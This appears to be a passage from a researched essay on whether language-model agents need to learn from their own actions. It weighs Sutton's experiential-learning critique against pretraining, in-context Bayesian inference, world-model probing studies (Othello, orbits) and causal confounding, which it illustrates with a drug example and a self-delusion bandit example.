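The big world hypothesis makes a strong case that a useful agent needs local information that no developer could have supplied in advance, but it does not show that this information has to go into the weights. Huang asked Sequoia Capital's guests why shared skills could not be stored in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed accepted that context can help, but he gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of how their body is positioned. At first they cannot walk, and they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. A note saying "watch your feet" would not have been enough, because the brain had to rebuild the skill. Experiments are needed to find out whether office work or programming often requires such drastic relearning.

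Javed's position is milder than the phrase "dead end" suggests. He told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that the big disagreement is about what happens afterwards, when learning stops. He does not think they can simply switch learning back on, because updating a whole network on one new example damages what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. He and Sutton would train a new model from scratch with algorithms that also learn how fast each weight should change. But catastrophic forgetting affects many kinds of neural networks. In a Singapore lecture reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton said that most existing RL algorithms cannot learn continually either.

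Sutton also claimed that no AI system learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he expected someone might have a counterexample. EMPA, the game player from the previous section, is one. Javed narrowed the claim, saying that no AI system plans with abstractions it discovered itself. EMPA is not a counterexample to this version, because its designers supplied the vocabulary it uses to describe games.

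### Two ways to reduce a prediction error

In active inference, the brain predicts its sensations with a generative model of how hidden causes produce them. An organism can reduce the prediction error, the gap between predicted and actual sensations, by changing either its model or the world.

Suppose someone walks into a living room expecting it to be 20°C, and it feels like 17°C. The theory measures the mismatch with a quantity called free energy. If the person trusts the sensation and the expectation equally, a simplified version is:

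F = ½(sensation − belief)² + ½(belief − expectation)²

While the person still believes that the room is at 20°C, F is 4.5. Perception lowers F by changing the belief, and the best compromise, 18.5°C, brings it down to 2.25. If the person instead acts to change the sensation, by turning on the heating until the room is at 20°C, F drops to zero.

The formula does not explain why anyone would turn on the heating instead of getting used to the cold. According to the theory, some expectations are very hard to change because an organism that stopped fulfilling them would die. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) contrasts living agents with language models, whose predictions come from the preceding text and the statistics of language. A living agent's predictions come from its history and from the requirement that its sensations stay typical of the state in which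 it lives, and it acts to make those predictions come true.

An organism's wants are therefore a kind of prediction, and the theory needs no separate reward. In many versions of the theory, the agent chooses between plans using expected free energy. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* explains that this quantity combines how well a plan's likely outcomes match the agent's preferences with how much uncertainty they would remove. The expected reduction in uncertainty is the same expected information gain that made abcd a good test string.

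In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues use this theory to argue that language models lack real understanding. The group includes the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed active inference, and the philosopher Andy Clark. They argue that an organism's generative model must capture and control how its actions change its sensations. The organism keeps intervening in the world, and each intervention tests its best model. They consider this testing essential to real understanding, and a model that learns passively does not do it.

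They also argue that an organism predicts in order to stay alive, so being wrong has consequences for it. *The Problem of Meaning* argues more generally that the information in a computer means something to its users but nothing to the computer. The paper proposes that an imperative to minimize expected free energy could give an artificial agent a standard of its own. It also raises the objection that such an agent might only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent.

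Even if organisms get their understanding by acting, there may be other ways to get it. In their 2026 paper on grounded world models, Pezzulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits. They also allow that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. This is a weaker claim than the 2024 one, and the evidence supports it better.

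### Models that act but barely see the effects

Kulveit and colleagues answered *Generating meaning* in 2023, before it appeared in a journal issue. They accept active inference but deny that language models are passive by nature. A model can affect the world through the people who carry out its plans, through other software, and through the ideas that people pick up from chatbots, but it receives little information about the results.

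Kulveit and colleagues compare pretraining to hearing nothing but other people's conversations, which switch every few minutes to a different year and set of speakers. Such a listener would have trouble telling a report from a fantasy tale, and they think this partly explains why models state falsehoods as fact. They also describe a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and wants to know which figure on the screens is them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would work much better.

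They regard in-context learning, web search and RL from human feedback as minimal versions of a closed loop, because nothing that a model does in deployment feeds back into its later training. They foresaw three ways for that to change, in order of increasing tightness:

1. A model's outputs become training data for the next generation, for example because people publish them and nobody filters them out. Huang told Sequoia Capital's audience that the big labs are working on synthetic data. Where a language model writes that data, developers have taken this route, though the text comes back with no trace of what happened when anyone acted on it.
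2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has taken a route much like this one with its autocomplete model, Tab.
3. The model learns continuously, with each output and each user's response serving directly as a training signal. Cursor has gone only part of the way, because as Javed understands it, the company gathers data from thousands or millions of users and then makes one update.

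Kulveit and colleagues expected that closing the loop would make models tend to change the world to fit their predictions. The first route alone gives little reason to expect this. Gradient descent fits the weights to text that already exists, and it doesn't reward a model for having made that text more predictable. RL on real outcomes could produce such a tendency, but only if changing the world raised the reward.

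### What the critics disagree about

These critics would each build a different replacement for language models. Sutton wants an agent that pursues reward. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, and might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. Pezzulo and colleagues would not accept an arbitrary reward. They argue that in living things, signals of success and failure arise from the body's regulation of itself, and that needs are present from the start.

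The critics are also divided over built-in knowledge. Tenenbaum wants explicit models and strong starting assumptions about objects and people. Sutton reads the history of AI as showing that researchers who build in what they know end up losing. Pezzulo and colleagues are closer to Tenenbaum. They describe a recording of 109 neurons in a tiny worm. Although the worm was held still in a chamber, its neural activity formed distinct patterns for seven kinds of movement, including going forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that much of the worm's model of movement is built into its nervous system. They think that in more complex animals, action then aligns such built-in activity with the outside world.

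So no single addition to a language model could satisfy all of them. Training it to write and run explicit programs would bring it closer to what Tenenbaum wants without giving it needs. Training it on rewards from developers would give it goals in Sutton's sense, but Pezzulo and colleagues would object that the developers had imposed those goals.

### Which objections apply to a trained agent

Most of the arguments are strongest against a model that has only been pretrained. The table compares such a model with one that has also been trained with RL and now works as an agent with fixed weights.

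| Objection | Pretraining only | RL training, then use as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| It has no goal, so nothing it does is right or wrong | Holds | Fails where training scored the results |
| Its actions do not affect what it sees next | Holds | Fails |
| Nothing teaches it to predict what its actions will cause | Holds only in part, since some text records actions and results | Holds for the reward signal itself |
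| Its goals are not its own | It has no goals to start with | Holds if goals must come from a living body |
| What happens in deployment leaves no lasting change | Holds | Holds, unless developers retrain it or save notes |

The third objection still holds because RL reinforces successful actions but does not directly train the model to forecast the error messages or search results those actions produce. Sutton's transition model would learn from those observations. An agent may still get better at anticipating them, since good forecasts help it choose good actions, but it could also learn which actions succeed without learning why. Developers can add forecasting as a separate training task, as Qwen-AgentWorld did, so the objection applies to a common training method rather than to language models in general.

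The objection about goals is harder to test. Developers choose an agent's reward, but evolution could equally be said to have imposed hunger on animals. Pezzulo and colleagues can reply that hunger tracks something the animal needs to survive, while a language model needs nothing from a passed software test. That difference is real, but it concerns whether anything matters to the model. A system to which nothing matters could still revise its beliefs correctly.

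The last objection applies whatever the model learned from. After release, a failed attempt changes only the context, even if the agent practised on thousands of similar tasks during RL. Sutton's complaint about surprise and Kulveit and colleagues' complaint about deployment both apply here, and would apply equally to a robot that learned entirely from experience before its weights were frozen.

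## The case that the loop is unnecessary or already there

Sutton's opponents defend different positions. Some think a model can learn how the world works without acting, because people have already acted and written down the results. Others think current models already act and revise, but at two different speeds. Patel and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, argue more modestly that copying people is a good way to prepare for learning from experience.

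### Predicting text well enough

In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel that a model trained to predict text could in principle surpass the people who wrote it. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he said. He argued that to compress the statistics of text, a model has to work out what produces them, which is people with thoughts, feelings and ideas. It could then estimate what someone with far more insight than any real person would do.

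Training might push a model this way because better predictions lower its loss. Suppose someone on a repair forum writes "I tightened the valve, but the boiler still", and the only plausible next words are "leaked" and "rattled". A model that has learned only that both complaints are common might give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that infers from the earlier posts that a pipe is cracked might give "leaked" 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 if that is the next word. Someone had to tighten the valve to produce this result, but the model still learns from it, just as someone who reads the abcd result in a log learns as much as the person who ran the test.

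*Simulators* (2022), an Alignment Forum essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, extends this reasoning. It argues that if a model's loss on new text kept falling, the model would eventually have to predict every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. Janus leaves open whether present methods can get close to that point.

The essay also bears on Sutton's complaint that language models have no goals. Janus distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and events in the text it produces. The model need not share a character's aims, just as the laws of physics govern a person without sharing that person's aims. It can continue a story about a smuggler by working out whom to bribe and how to get a visa, or by having the smuggler arrested. Janus thinks that such characters can form and test hypotheses,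 so a model with no goals of its own might still run the learning loop by predicting a character who runs it. However, a test needs a result from outside the model, because an outcome that the model writes itself is just another prediction.

Sutton usually answers that text teaches a model what people say, not what happens. That is too strong, because some text, such as a forum post, reports what happened. His point about generalization is better. He told Patel that gradient descent will find a solution to the problems a model has seen, but that nothing in the algorithm makes it find one that also works on new problems. For example, "reverse" and "swap" have the same loss on a log of three-letter strings, so training could favour one only for some other reason. Janus's limit avoids this problem only if the text covers every case that matters. Developers could try to fill the gaps with model-generated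 text, but Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data is "a big mistake".

Sutskever sounded more cautious in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", and he said that models generalize far worse than people do. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and learned much less than a model, but understands what they have learned more deeply and avoids mistakes that the model makes. This is compatible with his 2023 claim, which was about a model that predicts well enough. A real model can predict most text well and still represent the reality behind it poorly.

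### A slow loop and a fast one

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* explains that a program that learns to play Pac-Man involves two algorithms. The inner algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, while the outer one edits the inner one to make it play better. A language model can work similarly. RL training edits the weights between versions, and each resulting model adapts to what it reads during a task. On this view, the learning loop already exists, with lasting changes made in training and quick ones made in context.

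In his interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Patel compared the two speeds to evolution and a human lifetime. Evolution shaped the brain, but a person learns by a different process. Similarly, gradient descent produces the ability to learn in context, which then works differently from gradient descent.

He also estimated how much a model stores at each speed. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the weights hold roughly 0.07 bits per token of training text. The same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token in its context, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed that this matters, and compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. But the figures measure storage, not learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a single token carries at most 17 bits of information,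 however many kilobytes the model uses to represent it.

A third, slower loop would run through published text, as Kulveit and colleagues described. In an example from *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a chatbot explains a formula, readers repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces whatever calculation produced the explanation.

Critics can answer that the fast and slow loops are not connected, because what an agent learns in its context reaches the weights only if developers record it and train on the record. The slow loop also depends on people to choose what the model is taught. In his follow-up essay making the strongest case he can for Sutton's view, Patel describes RL environments as playgrounds that humans furnish to teach particular skills. He adds that most of the computing power used for a language model goes into running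 it after release, when its weights do not change.

Patel would like to connect the loops by letting a model request its own fine-tuning, so that RL could reward it for teaching itself well. But researchers have told him that the simplest approach, training on every token the model observes, does not work well. He says he is agnostic about the alternatives.

### In-context learning as inference over hidden rules

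How much the fast loop can do depends on what kind of learning happens in a context. One influential account treats it as Bayesian inference, with the text coming from a hidden rule that the model has to guess. To predict the next token, an ideal reasoner averages the predictions of all the candidate rules:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | rule, context) × p(rule | context), summed over the candidate rules

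The last factor is the rule's posterior. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) gives the same formula with an integral in place of the sum, for rules that vary continuously.

For example, suppose a sequence of As and Bs comes from one of three equally common sources. One produces A 50% of the time, another 90%, and the third 10%. The sequence begins A, A, B.

| Letters so far | Balanced | Mostly A | Mostly B | Probability that the next letter is A |
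|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| A, A | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| A, A, B | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

After two As, the reasoner rates the "mostly A" source likeliest and gives B a probability of only 0.20. When B appears anyway, the balanced source becomes the likeliest. The formula averages over all three sources instead of using only the likeliest, so the new prediction, 0.63, differs from what any one source would give.

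A neural network can learn to output these numbers without anyone programming the formula into it. If its training data consist of many such sequences, these are the predictions that minimize average next-token loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as amortized inference: the network learns the compute-intensive calculation once, during pretraining, and reuses it afterwards.

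Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that ordinary documents can teach a model to learn from examples in its prompt. A document usually keeps to its subject, so a model that infers the hidden concept behind the early sentences will predict the later ones better. When a prompt contains several solved examples, the model infers the concept they share. On a small artificial dataset, the researchers found this in-context learning both in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in an older type called LSTMs. Larger models did it better even when their pretraining loss was no lower. The order of the examples also affected the results, though it would not affect the answer of a reasoner who treated the examples as independent.

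*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer for 200,000 steps on artificial problems where the exact Bayesian answer could be calculated. Over 1,000 test prompts, the average gap between the transformer's answer and the Bayesian one was below 0.01, and it fell almost to zero after three or four examples in the prompt.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to revise its predictions about as well as possible, at least on simple problems, but much weaker evidence about how it does so. Karpathy told Patel that in-context learning might run a small gradient descent inside the network's layers, and he recalled a paper in which researchers set a network's weights by hand to do this. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes another possibility, where a transformer runs several statistical procedures and uses validation to choose among them.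 Both constructions show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but a trained one might do neither. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a way to look inside the network by comparing the exact posterior over a set of biased dice with coefficients read from its hidden states. A match would show that the network represents the correct posterior, but not how it computed it.

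The test is also hard to apply to real language models. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the hidden variable is only implicit and that researchers don't know or control it. Without a list of candidate rules and their priors, nobody can calculate what an ideal reasoner would predict for the next line of a legal contract, for example.

The account also leaves little room for new ideas. Suppose the letters in the example had been A, B, A, B, A, B. A person would see the pattern, but none of the three sources alternates. The formula therefore gives the balanced source a posterior of 0.91 and predicts A with a probability of 0.50, and it would still predict 0.50 after a thousand letters. A large model has been trained on many more rules, including alternation, so it may seldom have this problem. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026)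 also summarizes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often stayed close to the Bayesian answer on datasets unlike those in their training. But adjusting to unfamiliar data is easier than inventing a kind of rule that was absent from training.

The Bayesian account supports part of the two-speed reply. A model with fixed weights can compare a result with its prediction and revise what it predicts next, so Sutton is wrong if he thinks an unexpected event changes nothing. But the account gives no reason to expect that the model will choose good tests or that the revision will outlast the context.

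### Imitation as preparation for experience

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, doubts that the animals Sutton admires start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL system would, it would not get very far. Karpathy thinks that evolution gave the zebra's brain a powerful starting point. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on internet text, which he calls "our crappy evolution".

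A starting point is useful because RL needs some successes to reward. Suppose a computer task takes ten correct clicks in a row. An agent with a 1% chance of getting each click right will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward. If copying people has raised that chance to 80%, it will succeed in about 11% of its attempts. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and he told Patel that the project came far too early because the rewards were too rare. Developers now start from language models when they train such agents.

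Patel's follow-up essay makes a similar argument using Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. The supply will run out, but Patel points out that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. In reply to Sutton's point about Go, he notes that starting from human games did not stop AlphaGo from becoming better than any human. He sees human culture as another precedent, because people inherit their languages, laws and most of their technical knowledge from others.

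Patel does not fully accept the comparison with evolution. He told Karpathy that human DNA, which he put at three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. Evolution therefore seems to have supplied more a way of learning than a stock of knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills a model with facts and builds the circuits that let it learn in context. He suspects that the facts sometimes limit models, because they rely on them and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

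Sutton's answer to the problem of the first reward is to copy agents that have already learned. He told Patel that once one digital agent has learned from experience, developers could use a copy of it as the starting point for the next. He expects this to save much more effort than learning from people would. Only the first agent would then have to start from nothing, though somebody would still have to find a way to start its learning.

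Sutskever made an observation that is harder to reconcile with Karpathy's view. Evolution may well have prepared people to see and move, but it cannot have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People learn these quickly and reliably too, so Sutskever told Patel that they may have a better way of learning. If so, a good starting point would not be enough to close the gap between models and people.

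Karpathy agrees with much of Sutton's criticism. He accepts that human text is finite and biased, that people tune every stage of training, and that animals do not learn by having their actions dictated to them. He doubts only that anyone can find a single algorithm that learns everything from experience. He argues that Go is too simple and closed a world to prove that one exists, and that a newborn zebra does not start from nothing. He thinks developers are building "ghosts", imperfect copies of what people have written. Further training might or might not make them more like animals.

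### Four questions of fact

Much of this dispute is about what to call things, but the two sides also expect different answers to four questions that experiments could settle.

1. Can a model that learns only from records predict the results of actions missing from them? Researchers could remove one kind of action from the training data and compare the model's forecasts with what really happens. If the forecasts were poor, and a learner that could choose its own actions did well with the same amount of data, that would count in Sutton's favour.
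2. When a model's own attempt fails in an unfamiliar setting, does it change its idea of how the setting works? It might just be trying something else. To find out, researchers could give some runs false or uninformative results. A model that is really learning from its failures should do worse in those runs, and with true results it should pick tests that separate the remaining explanations.
3. Does the lesson last, and does it transfer? After clearing the context, researchers could give the model the old task again, then a new task that depends on the same lesson, and then some unrelated tasks to check that it has not lost other skills. They could compare a model that keeps notes with one whose weights have changed.
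4. Does the learner need a body? Two systems could start from the same pretrained model, with one acting through a robot and the other acting in software or studying recordings. If the robot's advantage disappeared once the other system had enough data, the body would have been a useful source of information but not a requirement. If the advantage remained, and extended to problems with nothing physical in them, the case for embodiment would be much stronger.

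## What can be learned from records alone

Records can replace action only if a learner can use them to find the rule that produced them and to work out what its own action would do. Many other rules may fit the records just as well, and the learner's action may have different effects from the same action taken by other people. Experiments on finding rules have had mixed results. The mathematics is clearer on the effects of one's own actions, which a model can get badly wrong even with unlimited data.

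### Patterns and generators

In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, the blogger Rohit Krishnan (2025) argues that language models trained on records mostly learn patterns rather than generators, the processes that produce the patterns. Infinitely many programs can output any given string of 1,000 characters, so a model that has seen only the string needs some further reason to pick the right one. The title refers to ancient astronomers who added circles upon circles (epicycles) to match the planets' movements and never arrived at the law of gravity. Krishnan thinks developers do much the same when they fix a model's mistakes one by one with more training.

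He tested the idea by training small transformers on elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step, where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so each rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 256 possible rules. He also trained networks on curves that combined three or four simple wave equations. He presents both as cases where the networks did not find the underlying rules.

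Cellular automata are useful here because it is easy to work out which rules fit the records. If the records include all eight combinations, only one rule fits. If the only combination missing is three black cells in a row, two rules fit, and no learner could tell from the records which is right. A network that fails in the first case has missed something that was in its data. Krishnan's tests are informal, though, and small networks are weak evidence about large ones. He concludes that models sometimes find the generator if they have enough varied data, but that this is neither easy nor usual.

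### What Gold's theorem does not show

Krishnan also appeals to a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold considered a learner who receives an endless list of sentences from some language and guesses the grammar after each one. Every sentence on the list is correct, and nobody tells the learner which other sentences would be wrong. Gold proved that for many families of languages, no method of guessing is certain to settle on the right grammar.

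For example, suppose every sentence in a language is a string of a's, and sentences may or may not have a maximum length. The learner has seen a, aa and aaa. If it guesses that any length is allowed, and the true maximum is three, no later example will correct it. If it instead always guesses that the longest string so far is the maximum, and there is no maximum, it will keep changing its guess forever. One good argument for acting is that a learner who could try out aaaa and see whether anyone objected would avoid this problem.

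However, Gold required the learner to succeed on every possible list, even lists arranged to mislead it. A probabilistic learner usually assumes the examples are a random sample, so the absence of long strings is evidence of a maximum. Suppose a language with no maximum would produce a string longer than three letters one time in eight. The chance that thirty strings from that language include none that long is about 2%, and for a hundred strings it is about one in 600,000. The learner can therefore become nearly certain of the maximum without any corrections. Next-token training is similar, because a model that gives probability to a fourth "a" has a higher loss whenever the string stops at three.

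A language model also only has to predict well, not name the exact grammar, so the theorem does not show that models cannot learn rules from text. But a learner can draw conclusions from what is missing from the records only if they are a fair sample of the cases it will meet later. Krishnan accepts that there are ways around the theorem and notes that models that reason and use tools generate some negative examples for themselves.

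### Finding a board and a robot inside a network

Some networks seem to recover a process that nobody showed them. The best-known case is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained a network on moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. The network received each game as a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each move, and learned to predict legal moves without ever seeing a board or the rules.

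A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), stresses that the moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the network was learning how the game works rather than how to win. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the artificial dataset contained nearly 24 million games. Far more games are possible, so the network could not simply memorize them all.

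Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which keep changing. The researchers therefore tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a separate and much smaller model, to work out the state of each square from the network's internal activations, and found that the activations contained this information. In the terms of the learning loop, the network had formed a representation of hidden states from a record of moves alone.

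*LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* (MIT News, 2024) describes a similar experiment by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT. They trained a language model on solutions to more than a million random puzzles, where each solution was a program that steers a robot around a grid. The training data did not show how the robot moved when it followed a solution. By the end of training, the model's programs were correct 92.4% of the time. A probe could also read the robot's movements from the model's activations, and the probe became more accurate as the model got better at the puzzles.

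A probe can mislead because it is also trained. The model might store only the text of the instructions, and the probe might learn to compute from them where the robot goes. Jin and Rinard tested this by training a new probe in a "Bizarro World", where "up" meant "down" and so on. If the first probe had learned the meanings itself, the new one should have learned the reversed meanings just as well. It did much worse, so the original meanings were apparently already in the model.

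This is good evidence that a model can learn from a record of instructions what those instructions do. But the programming language was very simple and the model was small. Rinard told MIT News that the experiments were not designed to show whether the model uses its representation of the robot when solving a puzzle.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network uses the right model of the world when it has to learn something new. Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law that also applies to many other problems. It states that the force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r:

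F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned them into sequences of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict what came next. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. A physicist who knew Newton's law would need very few examples for this. The network trained on 1% of the true forces in our solar system and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems, and it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which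 the force does not depend on distance. The software recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a learner that started with the true masses, velocities and positions.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so one could object that the network could not have learned the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection. For the larger test, they included two force readings from each system they tested the network on. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it led to another wrong formula.

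More importantly, the network did not need Newton's law of gravitation in its original training. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict every position. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the task it is given, and knowing about forces would not have lowered that loss any further. The study shows that ordinary next-token training did not produce the law, not that a network could not represent it. Krishnan includes this caveat in a footnote, quoting two chatbots, GPT and Kimi. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier group that did recover the law from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. As in program induction, good starting assumptions can make up for what the data do not determine.

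The same researchers also went back to Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, fine-tuned several kinds of network on small sets of labelled games, and checked whether each network gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves was no better at this than an untrained one, scoring 0.70 against 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network trained to reproduce the board often got some of the discs wrong, but the board it produced still had exactly the right legal next moves.

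This is compatible with the earlier Othello results. A probe can show that the network contains information about the board, but the network may not use it when learning a new task. It seems to have learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves. That is enough for someone who only wants legal moves, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that prediction will lead to a model of the world that also works for other purposes.

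### When plus means minus

Language models have an advantage over the orbit network because people have written Newton's law down many times, so a model can learn both the law and its effects from text. The difficulty is then applying a rule correctly, even when it conflicts with more familiar patterns.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eleven models in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave each model a program and formal rules for running it, then asked for the final values of the variables. In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In another they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which appears in few texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models on short programs written by people. All five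 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Normal symbols | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most of the models could follow a new rule for a symbol they had rarely seen, but had much more trouble when the symbol already meant something else. Nearly all of them scored close to 100% when matching a rule with its description, so they could read the rules. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not solve the problem. With that prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 77% with normal symbols and 2% when their meanings were exchanged.

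Gemini 2.5 Pro is the obvious exception. Its score barely changed, so a language model can set aside a familiar meaning, at least in a short program. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its score fell from 69% with normal symbols to 39% with exchanged meanings. When the researchers asked for every step of a short program and not just the result, the best score of any model was 35%.

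These results support Krishnan's view that familiar patterns can override a rule, but they do not measure how well models discover rules, because the prompt contained the rules. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ so much from one another that newer ones may do much better. People would presumably make mistakes too if they had to read every plus as a minus for 800 lines.

### A drug that does nothing

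Even a model that fits its records perfectly can be wrong about the effects of its own actions. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same disease, 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill. Doctors gave a drug to 90 of the mild patients and 10 of the severe ones. The drug has no effect, so 90% of the mild patients and 30% of the severe ones recover whether or not they take it.

| | Mild patients who recovered | Severe patients who recovered | All patients who recovered |
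|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 84 of 100 |
| Not treated | 9 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 36 of 100 |

If the records omit severity, the drug appears to more than double the chance of recovery. Severity is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the action and the result. But 84% is still a correct prediction about the doctors' patients. Anyone who hears that a doctor treated a patient should expect the patient to recover, because treatment is a sign that the illness is mild.

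Now suppose that a model trained on these records starts to make the decisions. It writes "treat" for the next patient, reads that word as it would read a doctor's decision, and expects an 84% chance of recovery. But the model has not examined the patient, so its choice is not a sign of anything. If half of the new patients are mildly ill, only 60% will recover:

P(recovery | treat) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

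P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The first line uses the proportion of mild patients among those the doctors treated, while the second uses the proportion among all patients. The symbol "do" marks an intervention, an action that somebody imposes without the usual reasons for it. A million more records of the same kind would only make the model's estimate of 84% more precise.

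If the records include severity, the model can learn from them alone that the drug does nothing, by comparing mild patients with mild patients and severe with severe. If they do not, the model can give the drug to patients at random, and it will find that about 60% recover with or without it. The experiment works even if nobody knows what the hidden factor is. This is a stronger argument for acting than the abcd string example provides. In that example, a logged result was as good as one the learner had produced itself, because nothing hidden had influenced both the choice of string and the outcome.

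### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake self-delusion. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's records correctly predicts that the box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, which is wrong half the time.

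The mistake gets worse over repeated choices. The researchers simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert, who knows the best arm, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator has to infer the best arm from the history of pulls and payouts.

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The best arm fails 25% of the time and any other arm fails 75% of the time, so the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its own pull as an expert's, the pull also counts as evidence, because an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. The odds then rise by a factor of 6 and fall by a factor of 3, so they are twice as high after the failed pull as before it.

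Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for this imitator. In one it chose arm 3 nineteen times, although arm 1 was the best, and won only five times. In another it mostly chose arm 2. Only one run settled on arm 1. They also tested an imitator that treats its own pulls as interventions and learns only from the payouts. It tried more arms at first, and in all three runs it chose arm 1 at least four times in the last five pulls. (They compare this with the way the brain keeps track of its own movements, which may be why people cannot tickle themselves.)

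A language model can make the same mistake because its own words go into its context alongside everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. A customer says there are only tacos. The chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to saying there are cheeseburgers. On their account, the chatbot treats its own first answer as evidence about the menu. The Bayesian account of in-context learning has the same weakness. Its formula updates on every token in the context, but a model that is acting should update on the replies it gets and not on its own words.

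How much this matters depends on the task. If the context contains everything the expert knew, such as the results of a patient's examination, the model's choice adds no information and there is no delusion. The risk of delusion is greatest when the context is ambiguous and leaves out something that the people who wrote the training data knew.

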